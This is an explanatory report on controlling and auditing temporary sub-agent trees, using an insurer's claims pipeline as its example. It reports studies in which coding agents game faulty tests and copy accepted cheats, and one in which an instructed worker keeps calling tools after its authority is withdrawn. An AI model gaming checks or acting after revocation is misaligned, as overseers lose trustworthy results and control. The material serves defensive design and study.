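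These rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little, but the jump from 4% to 94% is very large. The reviewer's result is also discouraging, because although it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one went on to cheat. Agents may cheat after seeing a cheat because its acceptance signals permission, or because any cheat, even a rejected one, gives them a working method. The results suggest that both matter.

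Agents also began cheating without an example to copy. In teams whose record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence telling agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents without it. A firm could easily put a similar sentence in a template, for example "a fraud report is complete when every field contains an answer".

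To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without any accepted or rejected labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds.

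The comparison between 44% and 2% is less well controlled than the smaller experiments because, beyond placing the planted agent, Vaid didn't assign which agents would have a cheating neighbour. Agents also saw honest teammates fail, which alone raised cheating from 0% to 14% in a separate test. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

The headline figure is 20,111 agents, but an agent that worked for three rounds counts three times. About 80% of the total used GPT-5.6 Luna, and other models behaved differently. One accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, but GPT-5.6 Terra's only from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copying cheats more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on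 the set-up.

### What this means for approving agents

A firm that tests each agent alone could approve one that behaves very differently in a team. Luna cheated 7% of the time in one case and 94% in another, with the same weights and the same rule against cheating. A review of a template covers its instructions, model and tools, but the agent receives most of its context later.

The insurer could therefore test its fraud checker with realistic records, both good and bad, from other agents. For example, a reviewer might add earlier reports in which agents called a repair shop genuine without doing a search, but which still passed the automatic check. If the fraud checker then skips its own search, the template isn't ready, even if the checker did well when tested alone.

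The findings may not fully apply to an agent tree. Vaid's agents were peers that worked on the same problem and could see one another's solutions, while the insurer's file reader and payment drafter do different jobs and normally don't see each other's work. Vaid's tasks were also all programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

One experiment more closely resembles a parent agent briefing a child agent. An agent solved a problem after seeing a cheat that had been accepted, then wrote notes, and a fresh agent solved a second problem with only those notes. The fresh agents cheated 39% of the time, compared with 32% when the first agent had seen an empty record. With 168 agents in each group, chance could easily explain this gap, and a rough 95% range for the true difference is from 3 points lower to 17 points higher. When the first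 agent continued to the second problem in the same conversation, it cheated 70% of the time after seeing the accepted cheat and 32% after seeing an empty record.

This suggests that a short written briefing passes on much less of a bad habit than a full transcript does. In a tree, the greatest risk probably comes from forks, shared code and long-lived memory. Each of the insurer's trees handles one claim and then ends, but they all read the claims history. If fraud checkers save their reports there, a shortcut that the system accepts on Monday could reach hundreds of new agents by Tuesday.

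Warnings reduce cheating, but they work better before a cheat has been accepted. When a team's record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent reduced that number to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat was unlabelled, but 82% did if the record had marked it as accepted. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and warning the team before the work is accepted. A parent agent correcting a child therefore has reason to send the correction before the system approves any work based on the mistake.

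### How much should a child be told?

Withholding context from a child limits the spread of errors, but it can also leave the child without information about its purpose and limits. Suppose an employee has told the orchestrator not to contact the repair shop because the police are investigating it. A fraud checker told only to "find out whether this shop exists" might send the shop an enquiry. OpenClaw's exclusion of user and memory files has the same drawback if an owner has written a limit in one of them.

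The insurer could put standing rules in a file that every child receives, which is roughly the role of AGENTS.md in OpenClaw. That makes it harder for a parent to forget to pass them on. But anyone who can edit the file can influence every new agent, which makes it an attractive target, so agents shouldn't have permission to change it. Written rules aren't enough for the most important limits. If the fraud checker must never contact a repair shop, it shouldn't have a tool that lets it do so.

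There is little evidence on how much context makes child agents most effective. The AOrchestra test described earlier offers slight support for letting the parent select the relevant history, but selecting well is difficult, and a compromised parent could choose exactly the wrong parts.

### Structured handoffs

A structured handoff replaces the copied conversation with a short form that the harness can check. For the fraud checker on claim 311, it might look like this:

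| Field | Content | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether the repair shop exists and whether the claimant has made similar claims | Orchestrator |
| Facts | Invoice for $1,900, with its page in the claim file | Orchestrator |
| Limits | Don't contact the shop; report gaps instead of guessing | Template and claim record |
| Known problems | The shop's phone number is illegible | Orchestrator |
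| Version | Claim file, version 7 | Harness |

The orchestrator can't leave out the limits, because it doesn't write them. When the claimant corrects the invoice to $1,400 at minute three, the claim file becomes version 8. The fraud checker's report is still marked version 7, so the harness can refuse to create a payment drafter until an agent has checked the new amount. This works only if the correction reaches the claim file. If it stays in the orchestrator's conversation, the version number doesn't change.

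Results returned to the parent need a similar form. When a child finishes, OpenClaw gives the parent a block with the child's identity, the task, a status and the result. The software that ran the child sets the status, so a child that timed out can't report its status as successful. OpenClaw instructs the parent to verify the result before deciding whether the task is complete, and to treat it as evidence that can't override the user's or operator's rules. Under the older documentation, the parent only had to rewrite the result in a normal voice.

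The result is still free text, and telling a model to treat text as evidence doesn't guarantee that it will. The quarantined reader described earlier gives a firmer guarantee because it can return only one of three words, but few tasks can be done with such a limited answer.

The evidence for structured handoffs is mostly indirect. Vaid's experiment with written notes supports passing on less than a transcript, although the notes had no fixed fields. Another experiment supports including a field for known problems. When a written admission that the test was faulty appeared above the accepted cheat, GPT-5.6 Terra's copying rate dropped from 61% to 32% and GPT-4.1's from 86% to 44%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's only went from 95% to 81%. These results don't show whether a form works better than a carefully written paragraph.

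A form can also omit something that nobody expected to matter, such as the date of the accident. The fraud checker could then request that one item by name, as it would request an extra permission. The harness could answer from the current claim file, so the child would get a newer copy than its parent read.

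## Stopping sub-agents and withdrawing their authority

If a correction can't reach a running fraud checker in time, the insurer can stop the checker instead. But stopping an agent can mean any of five events, and none of them guarantees the others. Suppose that drafted payments wait in a queue until the payment system sends them at 5 p.m. On claim 311, each event could then happen alone:

| Event | What can continue afterwards |
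|---|---|
| The task ends | The fraud checker reports after four minutes, but its six-minute credential works for another two |
| The process stops | The harness kills the payment drafter, but the $1,900 payment is still in the queue |
| The credential is withdrawn | The fraud checker can't query the claims history any more, but it keeps running and still has the records it read earlier |
| Pending effects are cancelled | An employee deletes the queued payment, but the orchestrator can create another payment drafter |
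| Stored data is removed | An operator deletes the fraud checker's saved transcript, but the running copy and its credential still work |

Terminating a sub-agent stops its process, and revoking its authority withdraws its permissions. L3M, the harness that Eisenach and colleagues wrote in Lean, does both when it retires an agent, by deleting the agent's working directory and permissions. A later operation, collecting, deletes the agent's inbox and its copy of its instructions. The log of what the agent did remains after both retirement and collection, so investigators can still use it later.

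### Who may end whom

A sensible default is that an agent may end its own descendants, people may end any agent, and siblings may not end each other. OpenClaw did not enforce the last rule when Cai, Zhang and Hei got one child agent to stop another with a plain request.

Letting a parent agent end its children is risky when a child's job is to check the parent's work. A manipulated orchestrator could end the fraud checker early and proceed to the payment. The insurer can remove the incentive to do this by having the harness refuse to create a payment drafter until the fraud checker has finished. An agent that monitors the whole tree should run outside the tree, where the orchestrator cannot end it.

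People need the right to stop any single instance, but they will rarely use it on one that runs for only 40 seconds. More often they will want to stop every instance working on one claim, or every instance created from a template that turns out to contain a bad instruction. The harness can find those instances in the record it made when each one started.

The harness should carry out an order to stop a sub-agent or withdraw its authority, whoever gives the order, because a model may not comply. In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, Deochake (2026) instructed a worker agent to ignore authentication errors and continue with all its tool calls. When the only defence was a guardrail that filters text, the worker made 20 more successful calls after the operator withdrew its authority.

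That was one test of an old, small model (GPT-4o-mini), and it involved an agent that should have stopped itself. Neither this nor the OpenClaw test shows how often an orchestrator ends its own sub-agents when told to. If the harness stops the sub-agents, the insurer doesn't have to rely on the orchestrator to do it.

### How a stopped run keeps acting

Like a crash, an ordinary cancellation can leave an orphan, with work still running that nobody is waiting for. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested this in six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents. Each test is a tiny workflow, with no language model, in which a tool adds a line to a log, which stands in for an email or a payment. Khan then checked whether the line appeared after the framework had reported that the run was over.

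| Framework | Run cancelled while a tool is working | Deadline passes while a tool is working |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Action still happens | Action still happens |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Action still happens | No late action |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Action still happens | Action still happens |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Action still happens | No late action; it refuses to put a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt |
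| CrewAI | Action still happens | It reports the timeout only after the action has happened |
| LangGraph.js | Action still happens | Action still happens |

In the five Python frameworks, the cancellation failures involve tools that run on a separate thread. Khan also tried tools written to be interruptible in three of those frameworks, and these stopped cleanly. An engineer who rewrites a tool for speed could therefore unknowingly lose the ability to cancel it. In LangGraph.js, even tools written to be interruptible kept running.

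Temporal, a system for running long jobs reliably, behaved similarly. A tool that never reported its progress still completed its action after the cancellation, but a version of the same tool that reported progress regularly stopped.

A pause for approval can fail in the same way. In all five of the frameworks that can ask for approval before an action, the pause held back only the action awaiting approval. If the orchestrator asked an employee to approve a payment and, in the same step, emailed the claimant that the money was coming, the email would go out whatever the employee decided. Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions scheduled alongside the pause went ahead, and none of the 694 that came in later steps or depended on the approval did.

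When LangGraph resumes after a pause, it reruns the interrupted step from the beginning, so any action taken earlier in that step happens twice. The insurer could then make the same payment twice.

These tests show that the failures exist but don't measure how often they occur. When live models chose the actions, 215 of 1,200 runs let an action through during a pause. But on tasks closer to ordinary customer service, the models made their changes one at a time and the problem didn't arise. Khan also collected 13 public incidents from three issue trackers. In these incidents, users ran into repeated actions or actions that followed a cancellation. This is a minimum count and can't be turned into a rate.

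Khan proposes routing every action through a gate outside the framework, which refuses actions from a cancelled run. In the tests, the gate blocked every failure and added about a millisecond to each write. It works only if no tool has another route to the outside world.

### Ending a whole tree

When L3M retires an agent that has children, it retires the whole subtree, deepest agents first. On claim 311, it would retire the web searcher before the fraud checker, and the orchestrator last. If the shutdown fails halfway, every remaining agent still has a running parent, so the harness can find them all by starting again from the top. Retiring the orchestrator first would immediately orphan its children.

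If the orchestrator is stopped last, it may treat the loss of a sub-agent, such as its fraud checker, as an ordinary failure and create another. The harness should therefore block new agents across the whole tree before it stops any existing ones. If the orchestrator itself is the problem, the harness should also withdraw the whole tree's credentials first.

L3M can also prevent many orphans. Its right to create agents has three levels: none, middle and full. At the middle level, a parent may start only children that the harness retires as soon as the call that created them returns. All of the insurer's sub-agents could work this way, because each delivers a single result. The harness still needs a time limit, because a crash may keep the call from ever returning.

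### Caps on numbers and spending

Limits on each parent multiply down a tree. OpenClaw's defaults allow five levels below the main agent and five active children for each agent, which adds up to

5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905

sub-agents at once. With OpenClaw's earlier default of a single level, the total was five. The machine or the model provider would probably give out before a tree reached 3,905, but the settings wouldn't stop it. The insurer's tree has four sub-agents, so a cap of eight for the whole tree would leave room for retries and catch a loop early.

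A cap on how many agents run at once doesn't limit how many run in total. If an orchestrator may have 20 children at a time and each finishes in 30 seconds, a 12-minute claim could get through

20 × 24 = 480

of them. A faulty orchestrator that keeps replacing finished children would never reach the cap. The harness needs a second limit on the total number created or on what they may spend.

L3M's budget of model calls is one such limit. Eisenach and colleagues warn that without it, only the provider's bill limits a session. The budget does not limit payments, because a single call can draft a large payment, so the insurer still needs its separate limit on money.

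Hard limits can leave work half done. If the budget runs out after the payment drafter has queued a payment but before anyone has updated the claim file, the next orchestrator may pay the claim again. The harness could reserve a few calls to finish or undo such steps.

### Credentials that lapse when the parent goes silent

Parakhin (2026) calculates in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* that an agent can make about 6,000 unauthorised calls if its credential is withdrawn 60 seconds late. A revocation order can also fail to arrive. Deochake's design, Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials (HBHC), avoids the need for one by keeping a child's credential valid only while its parent keeps sending regular signals that it is running.

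For the insurer's fraud checker, it would work like this:

1. Every ten seconds, the orchestrator signs a short message, called a heartbeat, that contains the number of the current ten-second period.
2. The fraud checker attaches the latest heartbeat to each request and adds its own signature.
3. The claims database checks both signatures, checks that this fraud checker belongs to this orchestrator, and uses its own clock to work out the heartbeat's age. It refuses any heartbeat more than 30 seconds old.

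If the orchestrator crashes or an operator stops it, the heartbeats end and the fraud checker's requests soon fail. The database needs only the orchestrator's public key and a clock, so the cutoff works even when the central login server is unreachable.

How long can the orphan keep acting? Let h be the time between heartbeats, W the greatest age the database accepts, and ε the most that its clock can run behind. Suppose W is a multiple of h, and the orchestrator stops at time t. The number in its last heartbeat is

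e = ⌊t/h⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, so eh ≤ t. When the database's clock shows s, it accepts this heartbeat as long as

⌊s/h⌋ − e ≤ W/h.

The condition fails once s reaches eh + W + h, which is no later than t + W + h. If the clock is running ε behind, the true time by then is up to ε later. The orphan can therefore act for at most

W + h + ε = 30 + 10 + 1 = 41 seconds.

The 41 seconds start only when the orchestrator stops. If an attacker controls the orchestrator but leaves it running, the heartbeats continue, and the time it takes someone to notice is added to the 41 seconds.

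For an orphaned fraud checker with five minutes left on its credential, 41 seconds is a clear improvement, but it may not help with the payment drafter, which needs only 30 seconds to finish its job. Deochake also tested a heartbeat every second, with a calculated limit of 5 seconds, and measured 4.68 seconds. Settings like these would suit the payment drafter better.

The most realistic test used five worker agents that made tool calls continuously. Deochake killed their orchestrator and counted the calls that still succeeded. With ordinary one-hour tokens, 175 calls succeeded in the 44.7 seconds Deochake observed, and the tokens were still valid for almost another hour. With heartbeats, 48 calls succeeded in the first 11.9 seconds and none after that.

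This test used tighter settings than Deochake recommends, with a limit of 20 seconds. The workers made about four calls a second in both cases, so under the recommended settings they could have made up to about 165 calls before losing access. Deochake's headline 90-fold reduction also depends on comparing 40 seconds with a one-hour token. The reduction is about ninefold when compared with the insurer's six-minute credential.

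In a tree with several levels, a service has to verify a signature for each level. If the database checked only for the fraud checker's heartbeat, a web searcher could carry on after the orchestrator had stopped, because the fraud checker would still be running. Deochake tested verification at each level on a tree of 49 agents in four levels. When the root stopped, the slowest agents at the three lower levels lost access 15.4 to 16.0 seconds later, so the delays didn't add up from one level to the next.

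The design can also lock out agents that have done nothing wrong. In a simulation in which 10% of heartbeats went missing, services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. If heartbeats stop arriving, every agent in the tree loses access within about 40 seconds, even if the orchestrator is healthy. The insurer can probably accept that for payments, since a late payment is easier to fix than a wrong one.

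The guarantee also assumes that nobody steals the orchestrator's signing key. A thief could keep producing valid heartbeats until every service rejected that key. Zhu and Wang, whose rules for forks and rollback appeared earlier, consider these credentials an efficient way to cut off all of an agent's descendants, provided the assumptions about heartbeats and clocks hold.

An orphaned sub-agent can keep running after its credential lapses, calling its model and adding costs, so the harness still has to find it and end it.

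### When authority comes from two parents

A web searcher that two claims share also complicates revocation. Suppose it works for two orchestrators, A on claim 311 and B on claim 312, and has created a page reader:

```
                     ┌──> orchestrator A ──┐
claims department ───┤                     ├──> web searcher ──> page reader
                     └──> orchestrator B ──┘
```

When claim 311 closes, the insurer withdraws the authority that A gave the searcher. The simplest rule is to withdraw all authority derived from it too. The searcher and the page reader then both stop, even though B is still using them for its own claim.

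Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose keeping any agent that still has a valid path from the top. Let G be the graph and reach(G) the set of agents that can be reached from the claims department by following the arrows. Removing an arrow e then withdraws authority from

reach(G) − reach(G without e),

which is the set of agents whose every path used that arrow.

| Arrow removed | Everything downstream loses authority | VERA's rule |
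|---|---|---|
| A → web searcher | Web searcher, page reader | Nobody |
| Claims department → A | A, web searcher, page reader | A |
| Web searcher → page reader | Page reader | Page reader |

Now suppose both claims close at the same moment, and the software works out the two withdrawals separately. Without A's arrow, the searcher still has a path through B. Without B's arrow, it still has a path through A. Each calculation finds that nobody loses authority, and combining the two answers gives the same result. But with both arrows gone, the searcher and the page reader have no path left. The correct calculation removes the whole set of arrows R at once:

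reach(G) − reach(G without R).

The software can also handle the withdrawals one at a time, as long as it updates the graph between them. The error occurs when it calculates both answers from the old graph, which can easily happen when many requests arrive together in an emergency.

Liu and colleagues measured how often this matters in 200 random graphs of 80 agents. They sampled 39,991 sets of two to four simultaneous withdrawals, all aimed at agents with several parents. In 21.25% of sets on average, working out each withdrawal separately and combining the results left at least one agent with authority it should have lost. The rate in a typical firm would probably be lower, because the sample concentrated on the agents where the problem can occur.

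They also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, 20 times each, and recorded which agents delegated to which. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had more than one parent. They then replayed 320 withdrawals in which the affected agent had another valid parent. VERA kept the agent every time, and the downstream rule removed it every time. Both results follow from the definitions, so the test is evidence that the software works, not that the rule is right. The researchers designed the workflows themselves, so 13 in 25 isn't an estimate of how common shared agents are.

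With VERA, finding which agents lose authority in a graph of 1,000 took about a millisecond, and checking the signed proof took 230 milliseconds. VERA relies on other software to deliver the withdrawal to the services that must act on it.

VERA's rule assumes that either parent's permission is enough. If the insurer requires both orchestrators to agree before a search, losing one should end the search. The rule also works better when a claim closes normally than when an attacker has interfered with it. If A passed malicious text to the searcher, the searcher keeps that text and its valid path through B. The insurer should then end the searcher whatever the graph shows, and let B start a new one.

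### Actions already under way

Even after the right agents lose their authority, their earlier actions may still take effect. Revoking the payment drafter's credential doesn't remove a payment from the queue or recall an email. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which a worker elsewhere can still act on a message that a queue had already accepted, even though the controller has received confirmation of a cancellation, revoked the token and seen the process exit.

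They define a state, called quiescence, in which nothing more can take effect under the old authority and every action that got through before the cut-off has been accounted for. Other work may continue, so the state belongs to one source of authority and not to the whole system. For claim 311, the insurer would reach it in four steps:

1. **Cut.** The insurer retires the claim's current authority in a permanent record. From then on, nobody can use it to create agents or credentials. The same entry fixes the list of places where the old authority could still take effect, and of messages already on their way.
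2. **Fence.** Each of those places, such as the payment system, sets up a barrier that refuses any later action under the old authority. An action accepted before the barrier gets a receipt.
3. **Account for messages.** Every message on the list must have exactly one ending. The receiving system accepted it and now tracks the resulting work, the barrier refused it, or it expired. Checking that all the queues are empty isn't enough, because a message can be between two of them.
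4. **Decide.** The claim is quiescent, not quiescent, or indeterminate because evidence is missing. Waiting longer never turns missing evidence into success.

The cut and the fence can't happen at the same instant, because the payment system has to learn about the cut first. Suppose an employee stops claim 311 at noon and the payment system's barrier is up four seconds later. The outcome for each payment depends on when the payment system last checks authority:

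| Payment draft arrives | Last check when the draft enters the queue | Last check when the money leaves at 5 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 11:58 | Goes out unless someone cancels it | Refused at 5 p.m. |
| Two seconds after noon | Goes out unless someone cancels it | Refused at 5 p.m. |
| Five seconds after noon | Refused | Refused |

An insurer that wants to be able to stop payments should therefore check authority again when it sends the money. If it made only the earlier check, the procedure would still list the payments that got through, and an employee could cancel them by hand before 5 p.m.

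For shared agents, the procedure handles each task separately. When claim 311's authority ends, the shared web searcher may continue a search it was doing for claim 312. If both claims need a search that is running under claim 311's authority, the system can move it to claim 312's authority, but only in a single step and without changing what the search may do. This prevents an agent that is still needed for other work from using authority that has ended.

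Zhu and Wang tested the procedure on 17 cases in a small local system. In the main comparison, a worker process had already scheduled an action before anyone intervened:

| Intervention | Late actions that took effect |
|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 of 2 |
| Cut without a fence | 1 of 1 |
| Cut and fence | 0 of 2 |

The barrier also held in one case after a restart, and in another where a second process had started before the cut and was working from old information. All 17 cases came out as expected. A separately written checker confirmed every result and rejected all 44 records the researchers had deliberately altered.

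The scheduled action was the same each time, so the comparison gives good reason to think that the fence caused the difference. But the actions were harmless entries in a file, and no outside service was involved. The researchers prove that their procedure never wrongly declares quiescence, assuming that the list of places is complete, every action passes through one of them, and each one keeps accurate records. In practice, a complete list may be the hardest of these conditions to meet, because an agent with command-line access, for example, can reach services that nobody thought to include.

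Some outside services, possibly including email providers, offer neither a barrier nor a full list of what they have accepted. For these services, the verdict stays indeterminate however long the insurer waits. The insurer could send its agents' emails through its own gateway and put the barrier there, which would stop any email that hadn't yet left the gateway.

Quiescence also doesn't undo anything. L3M can restore the files an agent changed, but it can't recall a web request that has already left the machine. If an email telling the claimant to expect $1,900 has gone out, the insurer can only send a correction.

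## Reconstructing what a temporary team of agents did

Suppose the insurer pays the $1,900 on claim 311 and learns a week later that the repair shop doesn't exist. The five agents that handled the claim have all ended, so an auditor has to work from records. The auditor needs to know which step caused the wrong payment and on whose authority an agent took that step. Reid and colleagues call these causal attribution and principal attribution. A firm can achieve one without the other, for instance by finding the agent that made the mistake but not the department it was working for.

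The two questions need different records. Surapani and colleagues separate a delegation graph, which records who passed authority to whom, from an information graph, which records where content came from and where it went. On claim 311, the orchestrator directly authorized the payment drafter to draft the payment. The mistaken belief that the shop existed started with a web search and reached the orchestrator through the fraud checker.

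Reid and colleagues list three ways in which each kind of attribution can fail:

| Question | What goes wrong | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Which step caused it? | The record is incomplete | The log has no entry for the web searcher |
| Which step caused it? | The record is complete, but the decisive step is hard to find | The log holds every message, and several look slightly wrong |
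| Which step caused it? | No single step was decisive | Several reasonable decisions add up to a loss |
| On whose authority? | Agents share a credential | The claims agents and a reporting program use one account |
| On whose authority? | One agent serves several users | A web searcher works on two claims, and the log doesn't record which search was for which |
| On whose authority? | The agent's identity doesn't lead to an owner | The registry lists an owner who left the company last year |

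The three failures of authority are easier to fix. Reid and colleagues consider them gaps in a firm's own controls, which the firm can close with mature identity standards.

### Two logs of one payment

Suppose the insurer kept only the orchestrator's closing summary:

> Claim 311: invoice read, repair shop verified, no similar claims found, $1,900 payment to the shop drafted.

Now suppose that the harness also recorded each creation, handoff, tool call and ending. Leaving out the file reader, the log might look like this:

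| Minute | Agent | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Orchestrator | Created by the firm's software for the claims department |
| 2 | Fraud checker | Created by the orchestrator with claims history and web search; received the shop's name and address |
| 3 | Web searcher | Created by the fraud checker with web search only; received the shop's name |
| 4 | Web searcher | Searched for the name and found a shop in another city |
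| 5 | Web searcher | Returned "a repair shop with this name exists" and ended |
| 6 | Fraud checker | Returned "shop verified, no similar claims" and ended |
| 7 | Payment drafter | Created by the orchestrator with permission for one draft of up to $1,900; drafted $1,900 and ended |
| 12 | Orchestrator | Ended |

The log entry for minute 3 shows that the fraud checker had the address but didn't pass it to the web searcher. The searcher therefore matched the wrong shop, even though it correctly answered the question it received. If the log held only what each agent returned, the searcher would look careless.

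| Question | Can the summary answer it? | Can the harness's log answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| How much did the insurer pay, and to whom? | Yes | Yes |
| Which agents ran, and what created each one? | No | Yes |
| What did the web searcher look for and find? | No | Yes |
| Did any agent exceed its permissions? | No | Yes, for actions that went through the harness |
| On whose authority did the payment drafter act? | No | The claims department's; a named person's only if the registry has one |
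| Was any agent still running after the claim closed? | No | Yes |
| Why did the fraud checker leave out the address? | No | No |
| Would the address have changed the outcome? | No | Probably, but only a rerun could test it |

### Why a longer summary wouldn't help

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for building rules and audit records into the software that runs agents, argues that an orchestrator should never summarise its workers' records. If it reduces them to "the agent decided X", nobody can tell whether the worker made that decision or carried out one made further up. In the summary of claim 311, for example, "Repair shop verified" could mean that the orchestrator checked the shop, that a sub-agent did, or that a sub-agent asked another one to do it.

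SARC therefore stores the trace as a tree. When a worker finishes, its whole record goes under the call that created it, and each action carries the list

α = (P, planner, executor, tool, authority, checks).

P is the chain from the original principal down to the acting agent. The planner is the agent that chose the action, and the executor is the agent that made the call. The last two items are the permissions in force at that moment and the rules the software tested, with their results. For the payment on claim 311, P would run from the claims department through the orchestrator to the payment drafter. The orchestrator would be the planner, and the payment drafter would be the executor.

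Besanson also describes "attribution dilution", in which the log shows which agent took each action, but the tree of agents is so deep that the connection to the original principal is no longer clear. An attacker who can influence the tree's depth could cause this deliberately, a problem Besanson leaves open. Capping the depth would at least limit the dilution.

The evidence for SARC comes from a simulated purchasing task. A program checked the traces of 50 runs and found that they included, for every action, the chain of principals and a result for each rule that applied. This is a good test of whether the software keeps the records it should. Besanson didn't test whether a full tree helps investigators find the causes of failures more often than a summary does.

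### What the record should contain

SARC's list covers authority well but leaves out what each agent had read, which was the deciding evidence on claim 311. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much this matters. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and recorded the full input and output of every step, along with the tools' names, arguments and results. They also kept the agents' prompts and settings and the system's code. An AI investigator then tried to name the agent and the step responsible:

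| What the investigator could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Everything except prompts, settings and system design | 57% | 23% |
| Everything except the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

A firm can collect these records without rebuilding its agents. Chen and colleagues put a small piece of software between the agents and the model, where it copied every request and response.

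Full inputs take up space, because each call to a model usually repeats the conversation so far. If an agent takes n steps and each adds s bytes, the inputs come to about

s · n(n + 1) / 2.

If an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 2 kilobytes of text, saving the full text of every call takes about 10 megabytes, although only 0.2 megabytes of it is new. The harness can avoid most of this repetition by storing each piece of text once and listing which pieces each call contained.

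Managers seem to want such records. Elsayed and Jones report that 76.1% of the 370 executives they surveyed rated transparent audit trails as critical or highly critical. Their interviewees also wanted to know how an agent had logged in and which permissions were active when it made a decision. The table above suggests also recording the agent's full input.

### OpenTelemetry and agent trees

Many firms already collect traces of ordinary software with OpenTelemetry, an open standard. A trace consists of spans, each recording one operation with its own identifier, its parent's identifier and its start and end times. This structure suits an agent tree well. A span has only one parent but can link to others, so it could also represent a web searcher that two claims share.

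OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI include standard names for creating an agent, running one and calling a tool. In 2025 these conventions were still in development, so the names could change between versions. Recording prompts and messages was optional, and the recommended default was to leave it off because the text may be sensitive. An insurer that accepted the default would have the tree of agents but not the evidence that cleared the web searcher. It would also have to add its own fields for the permissions each agent held and the principal it worked for.

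Some common monitoring practices don't suit audits. To save money, many firms keep only a sample of their traces, which is enough to find a slow server but not to explain a single payment. OpenTelemetry's standard software also sends a span only after the operation has ended. If a machine crashes while the fraud checker is running, the checker's span may never arrive, even though an auditor would want to know about an interrupted agent. The line the harness saves when it creates each agent would at least show that the fraud checker had started.

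Records also have to be kept long enough to investigate late complaints. By default, Claude Code keeps sub-agent transcripts for 30 days, which would be too short for a complaint that arrives in the sixth week.

### Two definitions of the decisive step

With a complete log, the auditor still has to choose a step. Who&When, a test collection that Zhang, Yin and colleagues published in 2025, defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have saved the run:

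i* = min { i : the run succeeds if an agent gets step i right }.

Chen and colleagues look for the earliest step after which failure was inevitable:

t* = min { t : every possible continuation after step t fails }.

They also consider each agent's role. If a later agent was supposed to catch a mistake, the failure was still avoidable until that agent missed it.

These definitions can give different decisive steps for claim 311. Passing on the address at minute 3 would probably have prevented the payment, so that handoff is the decisive step under Who&When's rule. But suppose the fraud checker's template includes an instruction to compare search results with the invoice. Under the rule that Chen and colleagues use, the decisive step is then at minute 6, when the fraud checker returned "shop verified" without making the comparison. The same agent is at fault under both rules, but the insurer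 would make different fixes, such as adding an address field to the handoff under the first rule or enforcing the comparison under the second.

"Inevitable", taken literally, is also too strict for language models, because a later agent might always notice the mistake. In practice, people have to judge what counts as inevitable. When experts independently labelled the runs for Chen and colleagues, their agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They then settled the uncertain cases together. Some of the AI investigators' "wrong" answers may therefore match what a reasonable expert would have said.

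### How well models find the agent and the step

Who&When contains 184 failed runs. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes the agents in these runs as using GPT-4o. Of the runs, 126 are short, averaging about nine steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a system with a fixed team of agents, and can run to 130 steps. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that the original study reached a step accuracy of 25.5% on one set and 8.8% on the other.

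Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, improved on this by following the information backwards. Their method works in five stages:

1. Find the step at which the failure became visible. On claim 311, this would be the payment.
2. Work out which steps used information from which earlier ones.
3. Trace the error back through those connections, and look separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress.
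4. Select up to four suspect steps.
5. Ask a model whether correcting each suspect would have prevented the failure.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply gave the logs to newer models and asked them for the step. The results are close to those of the five-stage method, which used GPT-4o:

| Method | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs | Right agent, short runs | Right agent, long runs |
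|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 12.0% |
| Liao and colleagues | 50.0% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% | 65.1% | 67.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 82.1% |

The best models are now far better than chance, and on long runs they find the step about four times as often as the original study did. The rows for the three newer models seem to come from only 63 short runs and 28 long ones, because the percentages fit those totals. If so, Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.6 Terra on the long runs by a single run, 11 to 10. These rows also aren't strictly comparable with the other two, which use the whole collection.

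Naming the agent that caused a failure is much easier than finding the step, partly because there are only a few agents to choose from. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of the long runs but the right step in only 6.9%. Naming the right agent helps little if the investigator blames it for something harmless. In the insurer's case, an engineer who knew only that the fraud checker was at fault wouldn't know whether to change the handoff or the final comparison.

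A near miss may still be useful to a person reading the log. In *DeFA* (2026), one simple method found the exact step in 27.2% of the Who&When runs and came within three steps in 60.9%. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the runs have about nine steps and a window of three on either side covers seven of them.

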